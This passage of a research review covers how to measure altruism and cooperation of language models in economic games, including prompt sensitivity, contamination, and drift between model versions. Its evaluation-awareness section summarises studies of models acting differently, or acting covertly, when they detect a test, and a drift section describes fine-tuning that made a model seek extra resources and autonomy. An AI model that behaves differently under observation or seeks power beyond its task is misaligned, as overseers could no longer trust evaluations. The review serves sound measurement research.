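Three of the models barely shifted, while Opus 5 shifted by up to about 15% of the gamble's average value. The zeros may slightly understate the effect of wording. The last two columns cover only the most consistent 80% of the prompts, so a few wordings could have had larger effects. The sure amounts also rose in steps of a whole token, which would hide small shifts between steps.

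A bigger limitation is that the benchmark measures attitudes to risk, and its basic question has an easy numerical solution. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they more often calculate the average payoff and choose the higher number. This calculation gives the same answer whatever the wording. In the full-size OpenAI models, the sure amount judged equal to the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which matches this rule.

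In a dictator game, a model can't make such a calculation until it has decided how much the recipient counts. The benchmark's more realistic scenarios suggest that rewording changes answers more when the goal is left open in this way. When a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, models stayed cautious and rewording moved their answers by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. When the prompt left it unclear whether to maximise a quantity or show restraint, rewording moved answers by 0.15 to 0.24. These ranges come from three scenarios of each kind, so they are suggestive at best.

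Dividing money with a stranger seems closer to the unclear scenarios, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should maximise its own share. A model could still be very stable if it always applied a rule such as splitting evenly. The benchmark is good evidence that some recent models can ignore irrelevant wording, but researchers still need to test each model's stability in altruism games.

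### Letters, words and positions

If a prompt always offers "A" and then "B", a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separated the two by listing B first. The extra probability stayed with A, so the bias was towards the letter. Other models may favour a position instead. Foster's matching game can detect both biases because each letter names each action, and appears in each position, equally often.

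These biases matter most when a model has little reason to prefer either option. Foster found that order had its largest effect when the instructions told models to choose each action half the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that position bias occurred mainly in choices between options of similar value. This makes altruism harder to measure. Choices between outcomes that a model values almost equally give the most precise estimate of how much weight it puts on the recipient, but they are also the choices that the order of the options is most likely to decide.

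Meaningful action labels can also distort results. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated at or near 100% in a prisoner's dilemma whenever the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, even when the payoffs or the framing changed. When the actions were renamed Circle and Square, all four models played an inconsistent mixture of moves. Much of the original cooperation was therefore a response to the words, and is weak evidence of how the models weighed their partner's payoff.

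### Which changes should matter

A generous agent should respond to anything, such as group size, that affects what its gift costs, how much it helps, or who pays for it. Suppose each member of a public goods game receives 0.4 points for every point in the pool. Contributing a point costs the contributor 0.6 points and gives the other players a total of 1.2 in a group of four, or 2.8 in a group of eight. An agent that puts a constant weight w on the others' total payoff and 1 − w on its own should contribute if w is above 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or about 0.33, in the smaller group, and above 0.6/(0.6 + 2.8), or about 0.18, in the larger one. An agent with a w of 0.25 should therefore contribute only in the group of eight, and this change in behaviour would not be a sign of unreliability.

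An agent's choices shouldn't depend on the letter attached to an action, the action's place in a list, the layout of a persona or the use of "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", because these details carry no information about the game.

Moral language is less clear-cut because calling an action "exploiting" leaves the payoffs unchanged but suggests that the experimenter disapproves of it. An agent that cares only about payoffs should ignore the label, while one that tries to follow social norms might reasonably take it into account. When Ye and colleagues described the game in moral terms, cooperation rose. It makes sense to use neutral wording for the main measurement and to study the effect of moral wording separately.

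Reasoning is another difficult case. Users can run many models with or without it, and the two configurations may behave very differently, even though reasoning adds no facts about the game that would be expected to change a settled preference. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recommends treating the reasoning mode as a separate part of the design instead of averaging over it. Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 100% in one configuration and 1% in the other, so an average would describe neither.

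Perfect stability can also be a bad sign, as when a model passes half its tokens regardless of what they are worth to the recipient. Researchers should therefore look for answers that stay the same when the prompt is reworded but change when the price of giving changes.

### Procedure

The researcher should write several versions of each prompt before collecting the main data. Ten, the number Einwiller and colleagues used, is reasonable. Every version should state the same rules, payoffs and options and ask for the same form of answer, and a second person should check that they match. Translations need particular care. Han and colleagues found that the effect of payoff size varied between languages, but they couldn't attribute this to language alone because their Arabic and Chinese prompts also stated the objective differently.

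Fixing the versions in advance prevents the researcher from trying dozens of prompts and publishing the one with the most striking result, which is tempting when each attempt costs little. Messing cites work on text classification in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

Within each version, the actions should have neutral labels, such as letters, and every combination of label and position should appear equally often. With two letters and two positions, this takes four variants. Researchers should also report results by letter and by position, because balancing cancels a bias in the average but doesn't remove it from the model.

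The temperature should match ordinary use, perhaps with a second, lower setting as a check. Researchers can either fix one reasoning setting and limit their conclusions to it, or test several and report each. The choice can greatly affect the results. In *The Memory Curse*, explicit reasoning lowered Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation in a trust game by 93 points. GPT-OSS-120B's largest drop in any game was five points, but it cooperated only 9% of the time to begin with.

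Refusals and invalid answers should be reported with the results, because they may also depend on the wording. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, about how much autonomy an AI should have, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Discarding the refusals would leave only about a tenth of the replies from the gamble-first order. If a model refuses in 20% of dictator games and gives 40% of the money in the rest, its average over all games could be between 32% and 52%, depending on what it would have given in the games it refused.

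Replacing invalid answers with a default is risky. In SILICA's naming game, every agent originally saw the same list of names, and the software replaced any unreadable reply with the first name on it. Five models appeared to agree on that name from the first interaction. Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The same models still reached agreement, but after 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test could register a convention. He made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the delay.

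The statistical analysis should treat each run as one observation, however many rounds it contains, as SILICA's tests of the repeated games do. SILICA's one-round bargaining games come in batches of 50, with only two batches for each changed condition, so Bin Tareaf reports those results without significance tests.

To generalise beyond one wording, the analysis must also include the variation between wordings. If a researcher uses V wordings with R runs each, the variance of the average is

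s²/V + t²/(VR)

where s is the standard deviation between wordings and t the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. Suppose s is 10 percentage points and t is 15. With 1,000 runs of a single wording, the standard error appears to be about 0.5 points, but for a claim about wordings in general it is about 10. Ten runs of each of ten wordings bring it down to 3.5 with a tenth of the data.

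Wording sometimes adds little error. Messing found that accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. In a safety benchmark, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of model to judge the answers accounted for 43.8%. Researchers who use a second model to identify the size of gifts in free-text replies should therefore check its output, although extracting a number is easier than judging safety. A small pilot that varies the wording, order and settings can show where extra runs would reduce error most.

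Researchers should report the spread across prompts alongside the average. A model that gave 40% on average may have given between 38% and 42% under every wording, or anywhere from 5% to 75% depending on the wording. A single number is a reasonable summary of the model's generosity only in the first case.

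## Testing whether a model is repeating published results

A model that gives 40% under every wording may still be repeating something from its training data, because textbooks, papers and lecture notes describe the classic games and decades of results from them. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), training on test material can also concentrate a model's output on fewer answers, which makes the model look more consistent. Text-davinci-003 gave away about 30% in Johnson and Obradovich's dictator games, close to the 28% that people give on average across published experiments. That match doesn't show whether the model shares about as much as people do or was repeating a number common in its training data.

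*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found evidence in the 11–20 game that models may be repeating published results. Each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels, receives that amount, and earns 20 more by asking for exactly one less than the other player. People most often request 17. Over 1,000 sessions per model, most of the eight models requested 20 or 19, which takes less strategic reasoning. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in a better-known game of the same kind. When asked for the games' instructions, the models generally recited them perfectly for the classic games but couldn't produce them for the 11–20 game. The games also differ in ways other than how well known they are, so this doesn't prove that the models did well in the earlier studies because of memory.

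### Recalling a result, knowing it is a test, and following a norm

Recall of a typical result undermines the measurement. A model that gives 28% because it has read that people do so may give 28% whatever the gift costs, and its answer won't predict what it does in a situation nobody has written about. A model may also remember an answer from theory. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the textbook solutions to famous games, which in a dictator game would mean giving nothing. His own survey of the literature finds that models divide money more equally than people do, so retrieving textbook solutions can't fully explain their behaviour, but a selfish answer can still be a recalled one.

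Applying a general norm learned from text is different from repeating published results. For example, a model might learn that sharing equally with a stranger is fair and apply this to divisions it has never seen. People also learn norms from others, and the behavioural definition of altruism doesn't depend on where a choice came from. The norm is therefore part of what the researcher wants to measure, provided it carries over to unfamiliar games.

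A model's knowledge that it is in an experiment is a problem only if the model would otherwise choose differently. Human participants also know that they are in an experiment. But if a model shares with strangers in tests and exploits them in real tasks, the game predicts its behaviour poorly.

### Making the published answer unprofitable

SILICA, Bin Tareaf's test of twelve small open-weight models, tries to distinguish recall from a response to payoffs. It starts with the standard version of each game. Another version keeps the payoffs but changes the cover story and the names of the actions, so a model that knows the game only by its usual wording should behave differently. A further version also shifts the numbers, which helps detect a model that remembers a particular amount.

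These changes may not be enough. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of contamination in knowledge tests, concludes that paraphrasing counters word-for-word recall but that detecting more diffuse memorisation requires genuinely new material. SILICA's last version therefore changes the payoffs so that reproducing the published result is no longer advantageous. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating becomes the better move whatever the other player does. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives a fixed 40 points.

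Players in the ultimatum game divide 100 points, and in the standard version people often reject offers below about a third of the total. If the rules change so that the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, a responder who picks the larger payoff rejects an offer of 37 and accepts 45, while one who repeats the human pattern accepts both. Both reject 20, so only offers between about 30 and 40 distinguish them.

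In Bin Tareaf's original design, each model played both roles, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. He then gave every model the same offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50), with twenty games for each, under both sets of payoffs. In the table, a threshold is roughly the highest offer that a model rejects. A model that follows the payoffs would have a threshold of 37 when rejection pays 40.

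| Change when rejection pays 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Threshold where the payoff requires | R1-Distill |
| Threshold moves part of the way | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold moves the wrong way | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Threshold doesn't move | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen3-4B |
| Threshold appears, but at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| No threshold | Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3-mini, Qwen3-8B |

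R1-Distill, the only model in the group with reasoning training, rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen2.5-7B may deserve a better grade than Bin Tareaf gives it. Accepting and rejecting both pay 40 when the offer is 40, so a threshold of 40 doesn't reduce the model's payoff unless its choices near that offer were erratic.

A total rejection rate would hide these differences. On this schedule, a model that follows the payoffs rejects six of the nine offers, but so does a model that rejects two offers in three at random, on average. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, and its rejection rate of zero makes it look as if it is following the published script. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B rejected nearly every offer even in the standard game, where rejecting always loses the responder money,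 so a high rate makes them look as if they are responding to the new incentive. Counting the choices that fit the payoffs only partly solves the problem, because a model that rejects all nine offers loses points only on the offers of 45 and 50. Researchers should therefore report the rejection rate for each offer.

### When altruism looks like a failure to follow the payoffs

Bin Tareaf calls Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised threshold because its threshold of 30 matches the human one. But the model had no threshold in the standard game, where a memorised one should appear first.

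Altruism could also produce a threshold of 30. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, accepting 33 costs the responder 7 points and gives the proposer 67. By the earlier formula, the responder accepts if the weight w on the proposer's payoff is above 7/(7 + 67), or about 0.09. Accepting 30 costs 10 points and gives the proposer 70, so it requires a w above 10/(10 + 70), or about 0.13. A mildly altruistic responder with a w of 0.1 would reject 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did, and would accept every offer in the standard game. Qwen3-8B's acceptance of 10 points is consistent with a w above 1/4, although a habit of accepting offers is a simpler explanation.

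Giving the responder 40 points and the proposer 60 after a rejection would remove this ambiguity. Accepting 37 would then give the proposer only 3 more points than rejecting, and the responder 3 fewer. A selfish responder, an inequality-averse one and an altruistic one with a w below 1/2 would all reject 37 and accept 45, so it would be harder to justify a model's choice to accept 37.

SILICA's altered prisoner's dilemma gives clearer evidence of recall. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, although defecting no longer benefited it. Last-round defection is a well-known result in the standard game, and neither self-interest nor altruism explains it here. Bin Tareaf found this pattern in three of ten models.

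For frontier models, the closest comparison comes from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, in which the newer reasoning models always cooperated in the harmony game. They cooperated in only about 18% of rounds against extortionate partners in the prisoner's dilemma, so they weren't simply cooperating by default. This is good evidence that their choices depended on the payoffs, but it doesn't rule out that published results influenced their choices in the standard game.

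### Asking the model whether it knows the game

A simpler check is a recognition probe. The researcher shows the model the instructions and asks whether it can name the game, using a separate session because asking during the game could prompt the model to recall the literature. In SILICA, recognition did not predict any of the behavioural results that Bin Tareaf compared it with.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg used similar questions to challenge an experiment in which agents had to settle on a shared name. The model they questioned identified the task as a coordination game, answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it, and predicted rapid agreement. They argued that the experiment's results might come from training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that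 recognising a game doesn't prove that a model ignores the prompt and copies a known result. When they questioned several models, every reply assumed a single opponent, but the experiment paired agents with changing partners. The agents also didn't follow the recommended strategy of keeping their first successful name. If they had, the whole group could not have reached agreement.

Flint Ashery and colleagues are more worried about the ultimatum game. In their informal tests in early 2024, most of the models answered that they had based their choices on the existing literature. Such answers are weak evidence, since Gao and colleagues found that models' stated reasons often didn't match their choices. A model may also have absorbed a game's typical result without being able to name the game. Questions that test whether a model recognises a game are best used to decide which games most need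 a version with altered payoffs.

### Whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Most research on it concerns safety tests, and there seems to be no published study of its effect on giving or cooperation in a standard economic game.

The nearest evidence comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which includes a betting task with a note about a donation. Claude Opus 4.8 showed clear awareness of being tested in 5.1% of its raw reasoning records and 2.6% of the summaries of its reasoning. Weaker signs, such as a remark that the prompt was an attempt at manipulation, appeared in 53% of the raw records and 29% of the summaries, so researchers who see only summaries will miss many of these signs. These figures don't measure whether the model chose differently as a result of what it noticed.

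Telling models that someone is watching can change how they write. Covas (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between agents under five conditions. A measure of vocabulary variety changed by 22–25% when the prompt mentioned monitoring and by 18% when it mentioned only a passive audience. The agents had no money to divide, and a change in vocabulary may be unrelated to a change in generosity.

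Safety research gives mixed results on whether test awareness changes models' choices. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested, which changed how often they complied with harmful requests, but the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often a model acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared models' compliance with and without apparent oversight and found a gap of more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. It would be unsafe to assume either that test awareness makes models more generous or that it has no effect.

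Researchers also can't rely on models to mention that they recognise a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of six open-weight models. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies did. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so the signal may partly reflect differences in style. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently in tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the models' reasoning, the difference remained, though in one model it was only seven percentage points.

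An experimenter can test more directly whether being observed affects giving by changing the prompt. They could present the same dictator game with a statement that researchers will record the choice, without that statement, and as part of an ordinary office task. If the model gives more when the prompt mentions researchers, that would suggest observation affects its giving, although the model might also read the mention as a hint to be generous.

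### Keeping a test useful after publication

Contamination gets worse over a series because each publication can enter the training data of later models. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews audits of question-and-answer benchmarks and reports leakage rates of 1% to 45%, rising over time. It adds that paraphrased or translated items can get past developers' filters. Bin Tareaf has published SILICA's code and 8,220 transcripts, which lets others check his work, but a future model could learn from them that 37 is an offer to refuse. Later models may also imitate the behaviour of earlier ones described in their training data.

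Later models in the same series may also be more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that internal signals of this awareness grew with model size across 15 models. A forum review, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. If a new version gives more than its predecessor, it may have become more generous, seen the published results in training, or become better at recognising tests.

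Keeping some items private is the simplest remedy. The researcher can reuse them, so versions stay comparable, but outsiders can't inspect the wording or repeat the experiment. The items also aren't fully private when the developer runs the model, because the researcher has to send them to the developer.

Researchers can make it harder for a model to recall published results by generating new payoffs, which doesn't require keeping the games secret. Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 new strategic games, drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them. Random sampling let them draw conclusions about the whole family. New games have no published human results, so comparing a model with people requires recruiting players. To compare model versions, a researcher can fix the family in advance and draw new games for each version. If average giving varies between games with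 a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each version plays each of its 100 games many times, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2.1 points. This would reveal a large change in generosity but could miss a change of two or three points.

Disguising the task addresses both recall of published results and awareness of being tested. An agent might divide a shared computing budget with the same costs and benefits as in a dictator game. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, so giving the agent a sensible reason to make the choice may help more than adding invented names and emails. But an office setting brings its own norms and makes it unclear whose budget it is. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes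 checking how much such changes matter by testing whether choices made under some descriptions of a game predict choices under a description left out of the analysis.

For a long series of tests, it makes sense to run a small set of published games alongside fresh games from a fixed family, with a few disguised tasks as a check. The published games allow comparison with earlier models and human results, and the fresh games help show whether that comparison is still reliable. If giving in the published dictator game moves towards the published result of 28% from one model version to the next, while giving in equivalent fresh games stays at 45%, the later models have probably learned the published result.

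## Comparing model versions over time

A model's giving can appear to change between two tests because the developer changed the model, the provider changed how it runs the model, or the researcher changed the test. How to tell these causes apart depends on what the researcher is comparing.

Testing one version on several dates shows whether a deployed agent still behaves as it did when evaluated. It also shows how much results vary when nothing is supposed to have changed, which is a baseline every other comparison needs. Testing successive versions of one product line, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, shows what a customer can expect from an upgrade. Testing the best available model each year shows how the most capable systems treat others, which comes closest to addressing Johnson and Obradovich's question of whether altruism and self-interest develop with capability.

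The yearly series is the easiest to misread, because the best model may come from a different developer each year. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 led one year and GPT-5.4 the next. In Affonso's cooperation games, they cooperated 71.5% and 48.4% of the time, so the series would fall by 23 points even if neither developer's models had changed. Researchers should decide in advance which benchmark defines the best model, and plot a line for each developer beside the yearly series.

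### Cooperation across generations

Affonso's study has the broadest data on product lines. The table shows how often selected models cooperated across the study's ten cooperation games. The last column is the average of each model's cooperation rate after its partner cooperated and its rate after its partner defected. This average estimates how the models would have compared, in rounds after the first, if their partners had all been equally cooperative.

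| Product line | Model | Overall cooperation | With equally cooperative partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 43% |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 34% |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 7% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1% | 20% |
| | GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 37% |
| | GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 18% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 35% |
| Gemini Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 9% |
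| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 33% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 42% |
| Gemini Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 40% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 32% |

Among the smaller models, OpenAI's became much less cooperative and Google's much more cooperative. Both changes remain after adjusting for partners' behaviour, although Google's rise is smaller. A model partly determines how its partners behave, since a tit-for-tat player cooperates after the model does. The overall rate therefore measures how much the model cooperated in the games it played, while the adjusted rate measures how it responds to a given partner.

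Affonso describes OpenAI's decline in cooperation as 33-fold, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano one. Between generations, the Mini line fell eightfold and the Nano line tenfold. The 33-fold figure combines the Mini line's decline with the roughly fourfold difference between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Ratios also exaggerate changes near zero. If GPT-5 Nano's rate had been 0.75%, the decline would have been 67-fold, although fewer than one choice in a hundred would have been different. In percentage points, which are clearer here, the Mini line fell by 44 and the Nano line by about 14.

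GPT-5 Mini defected about 94% of the time, 1.9 times as often as GPT-4o Mini, which defected about half the time. The study's warning that an organisation upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently" therefore can't be right.

Cooperation among the larger models shows no steady trend. It collapsed in GPT-5.3, but in GPT-5.4 it was only five points lower than in GPT-4.1, well within the margin of error, so the apparent trend depends on which versions are compared. Google's line also reversed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperating 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso suggests that GPT-5.4 cooperated more than GPT-5 Mini and Nano because larger models cooperate more, but GPT-5.3, which isn't a Mini or Nano model either, cooperated less than GPT-4.1 Mini.

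Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable because the small models also played each other, while the large ones played only scripted partners, each just once per game. This matters for the gap of about 30 points between Anthropic's Haiku models and its larger ones, which Affonso takes as a sign that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. Partners had just cooperated before 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's moves but only 50% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. With equally cooperative partners, the gap between these two models shrinks from 32 points to about 12.

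The stated trial counts don't add up, because Affonso gives 54,560 trials for the small models and about 3,300 for the large ones, but a total of 51,906. The counts listed for individual models do sum to that total, with 47,969 for the small models and 3,937 for the large ones. The small models' counts are uneven, ranging from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash down to 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. When these models are ranked by count, the average gap between neighbours is about 200 trials, close to the 190 (38 games, five times each) that one more opponent would add. This pattern would arise if Affonso counted each match between two models for only one of them. If so, even the small models' averages come from different sets of opponents. That could shift the rates, but it can't explain why GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4o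 Mini.

More recent measurements come from a different game. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked models in July 2026 whether they would give up one credit so that a partner received three. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave in all 24 decisions when they knew nothing about the partner, and GPT-5.5 gave in 92%. Adding GPT-5.5 to the table above would not show that OpenAI's models had recovered, because the two studies differ in the game as well as the model. Wu and Xiao described round three of five, asked for a single decision, and told the model to finish with as many credits as possible.

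### Changes under an unchanged name

Some model names refer to one fixed release, while others refer to whichever release the provider recommends. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name the provider could switch to a different release. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Requesting a fixed release prevents such a switch, but results can still change.

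The clearest evidence of stability comes from moral dilemmas. Huang (2026) asked models the same questions twice in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% of the time after two weeks. Their average positions on the dilemmas moved by no more than 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1.

GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 85.6% of its answers after three to fourteen days, but its average position moved by less than 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.026. Its answers could differ this often without any change in the model. If a model gives its usual answer to each question 92% of the time, two sets of its answers will agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). The average is therefore more informative for tracking generosity than the share of identical answers. Huang doesn't present these results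 as proof that the models stayed the same, because the study hadn't set a threshold below which a difference would count as no change.

Another model in the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did change. Over seven weeks, a measure of how strongly the order of options influenced it moved by 0.091, although its identifier stayed the same. The least stable feature was how much the model reasoned when it could decide that for itself. This matters for altruism tests because reasoning can strongly affect whether a model cooperates.

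Wu and Xiao report a much larger change in a money game. The share of decisions in which uninformed agents gave a credit rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, under the same model name. Some of this rise could be chance. Most of the study's conditions had 24 decisions, and if both rates came from samples of that size, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Claude Sonnet 5's rate varied between 50% and 83% across six such samples that differed only in the stated number of participants and the date.

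A change in the model isn't the only possible explanation for results that differ over time. Wu and Xiao's records list Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their main model on 12 July and Claude Sonnet 5 from 13 July, so the name they used may have pointed to different releases. They also reached these models through the vendor's command-line program instead of sending requests directly. Huang intercepted the requests from such programs and found that Claude's program added a 136-character system text and a 369-character reminder even at its minimum setting. An update to the program could therefore change what the model reads without the researcher noticing.

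Wu and Xiao's main effects were more stable in direction. Models still gave less after a report that their current partner had refused to give, and still ignored the same report about someone else. But the size of an effect can change even when its direction doesn't. If a bad report reduces giving to zero, the drop is 60 percentage points from a starting rate of 60% and 93 points from a starting rate of 93%. Not every effect persisted. One version responded strongly to a percentage in the report, and another didn't respond to it at all.

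A third case shows how hard it can be to tell where a change came from. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as a judge and measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. Under the same dated model name, the score averaged 1.18 in May, was exactly zero in all eight June runs, and was back at about 1 or above on 27 June. Liu attributes the drop to a silent update by OpenAI. But the requests went through outside companies, and the score recovered after a switch from one to another. The eight exact zeros and the recovery look at least as much like a technical fault between the experiment and the model as like an update to the model itself.

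### How small a change a test can detect

Kaplan provides the most careful method so far for measuring drift, based on how laboratories calibrate scales. One of its tests checks whether a model declines options that would expand its own resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task requires. Declining needn't benefit anyone else, so it isn't altruism as defined here, but the same method would work for economic games.

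The test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, and the analysis treats each question, rather than each of the 180 prompts, as an independent observation. Each model answers every prompt twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. They typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

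Kaplan then caused drift deliberately, to see whether the test would detect it. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, replacing a varying share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table compares each copy with one trained only on correct answers, and shows how much less often it declined the self-interested options.

| Share of harmful answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
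|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

The 75% copy showed no change when tested with reasoning, but it was noticeably more self-interested with reasoning switched off, as a user might do to save money. Studies that track models over time should therefore test both settings where users can choose between them.

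The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. This came to about three points for Qwen with reasoning, whose answers varied little, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Using a better model to classify the answers would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the tested models. In a dictator game, where the answer is a number, the researcher may not need a classifier.

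When the test finds no change, Kaplan calculates how large a change it could have missed, using the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If that interval runs from −4 to 2 points, the researcher can rule out a change of more than four points in either direction, but not a change of three. An equivalence test applies the same idea with a margin chosen beforehand. Kaplan used five points as a reference but didn't choose that figure until after taking the measurements.

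In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven traits didn't change, although self-interest had clearly shifted. Averaging several economic games into one altruism score could hide a change in the same way. The shift in self-interest was about 18 points in the preliminary run, but 12 with a new set of questions. A result that stands out among many is likely to be partly luck, so a researcher who notices a large change in one game should test it again with new items before reporting its size.

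### A worked comparison

In this example with invented numbers, two versions of a model face the same choice between sharing and keeping a sum, 1,000 times on each of three dates.

| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A shares | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.430 |
| Version B shares | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.547 |

The difference is 0.117. If all 6,000 choices were independent, its standard error would be

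√(0.430 × 0.570/3,000 + 0.547 × 0.453/3,000) ≈ 0.013

so the difference would be about nine standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of ±0.025.

But each version's results vary too much between dates for this to be right. With 1,000 independent choices per date, the standard deviation between dates should be about 0.016, and here it is about 0.036. Something that affects a whole day's answers must be varying too, such as a change in how the provider runs the model. The analysis should therefore use the three daily averages for each version as its observations:

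√(0.036²/3 + 0.035²/3) ≈ 0.029

The difference is now about four standard errors from zero. Three dates per version give four degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval is ±2.78 × 0.029, or about ±0.08. Version B probably shares more, but the true difference could be from about 0.04 to 0.20.

Collecting more choices on the same dates would barely narrow this interval, because most of the error comes from variation between dates. Spreading the same 3,000 choices per version over ten dates, with 300 on each, would reduce the margin from ±0.08 to about ±0.04 if those dates varied as much as these three did.

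The result also depends on whether the researcher pairs the dates. If both versions ran on the same three days, the natural comparison is day by day, which gives differences of 0.13, 0.04 and 0.18. Their average is still 0.117, but the 95% interval widens to ±0.18 and includes zero. Pairing helps when the two versions' results rise and fall together, but here they moved in opposite directions, and three pairs leave only two degrees of freedom. The researcher should choose the analysis before seeing the data, to avoid the temptation to report whichever gives the clearer result.

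Suppose the researcher also decided in advance that only changes of at least 0.05 were worth reporting. The unpaired analysis shows that version B shares more, but not that it shares at least 0.05 more. Three dates are also too few to show that two versions are equivalent. Even if their averages were identical, the 90% interval would be about ±0.06, wider than the 0.05 margin. With ten dates, it would be about ±0.03, which would be narrow enough.

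### From a trend to its cause

Even a precise comparison between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini can't show which part of their training reduced cooperation. A new version may differ in size, training text, the examples it learned to imitate, the answers that reinforcement learning rewarded and how it reasons. Developers usually change several of these at once and rarely publish enough detail to separate their effects. A drop in cooperation might come from training that penalises giving in to users, more practice at mathematical problems, or textbook game theory in the training data.

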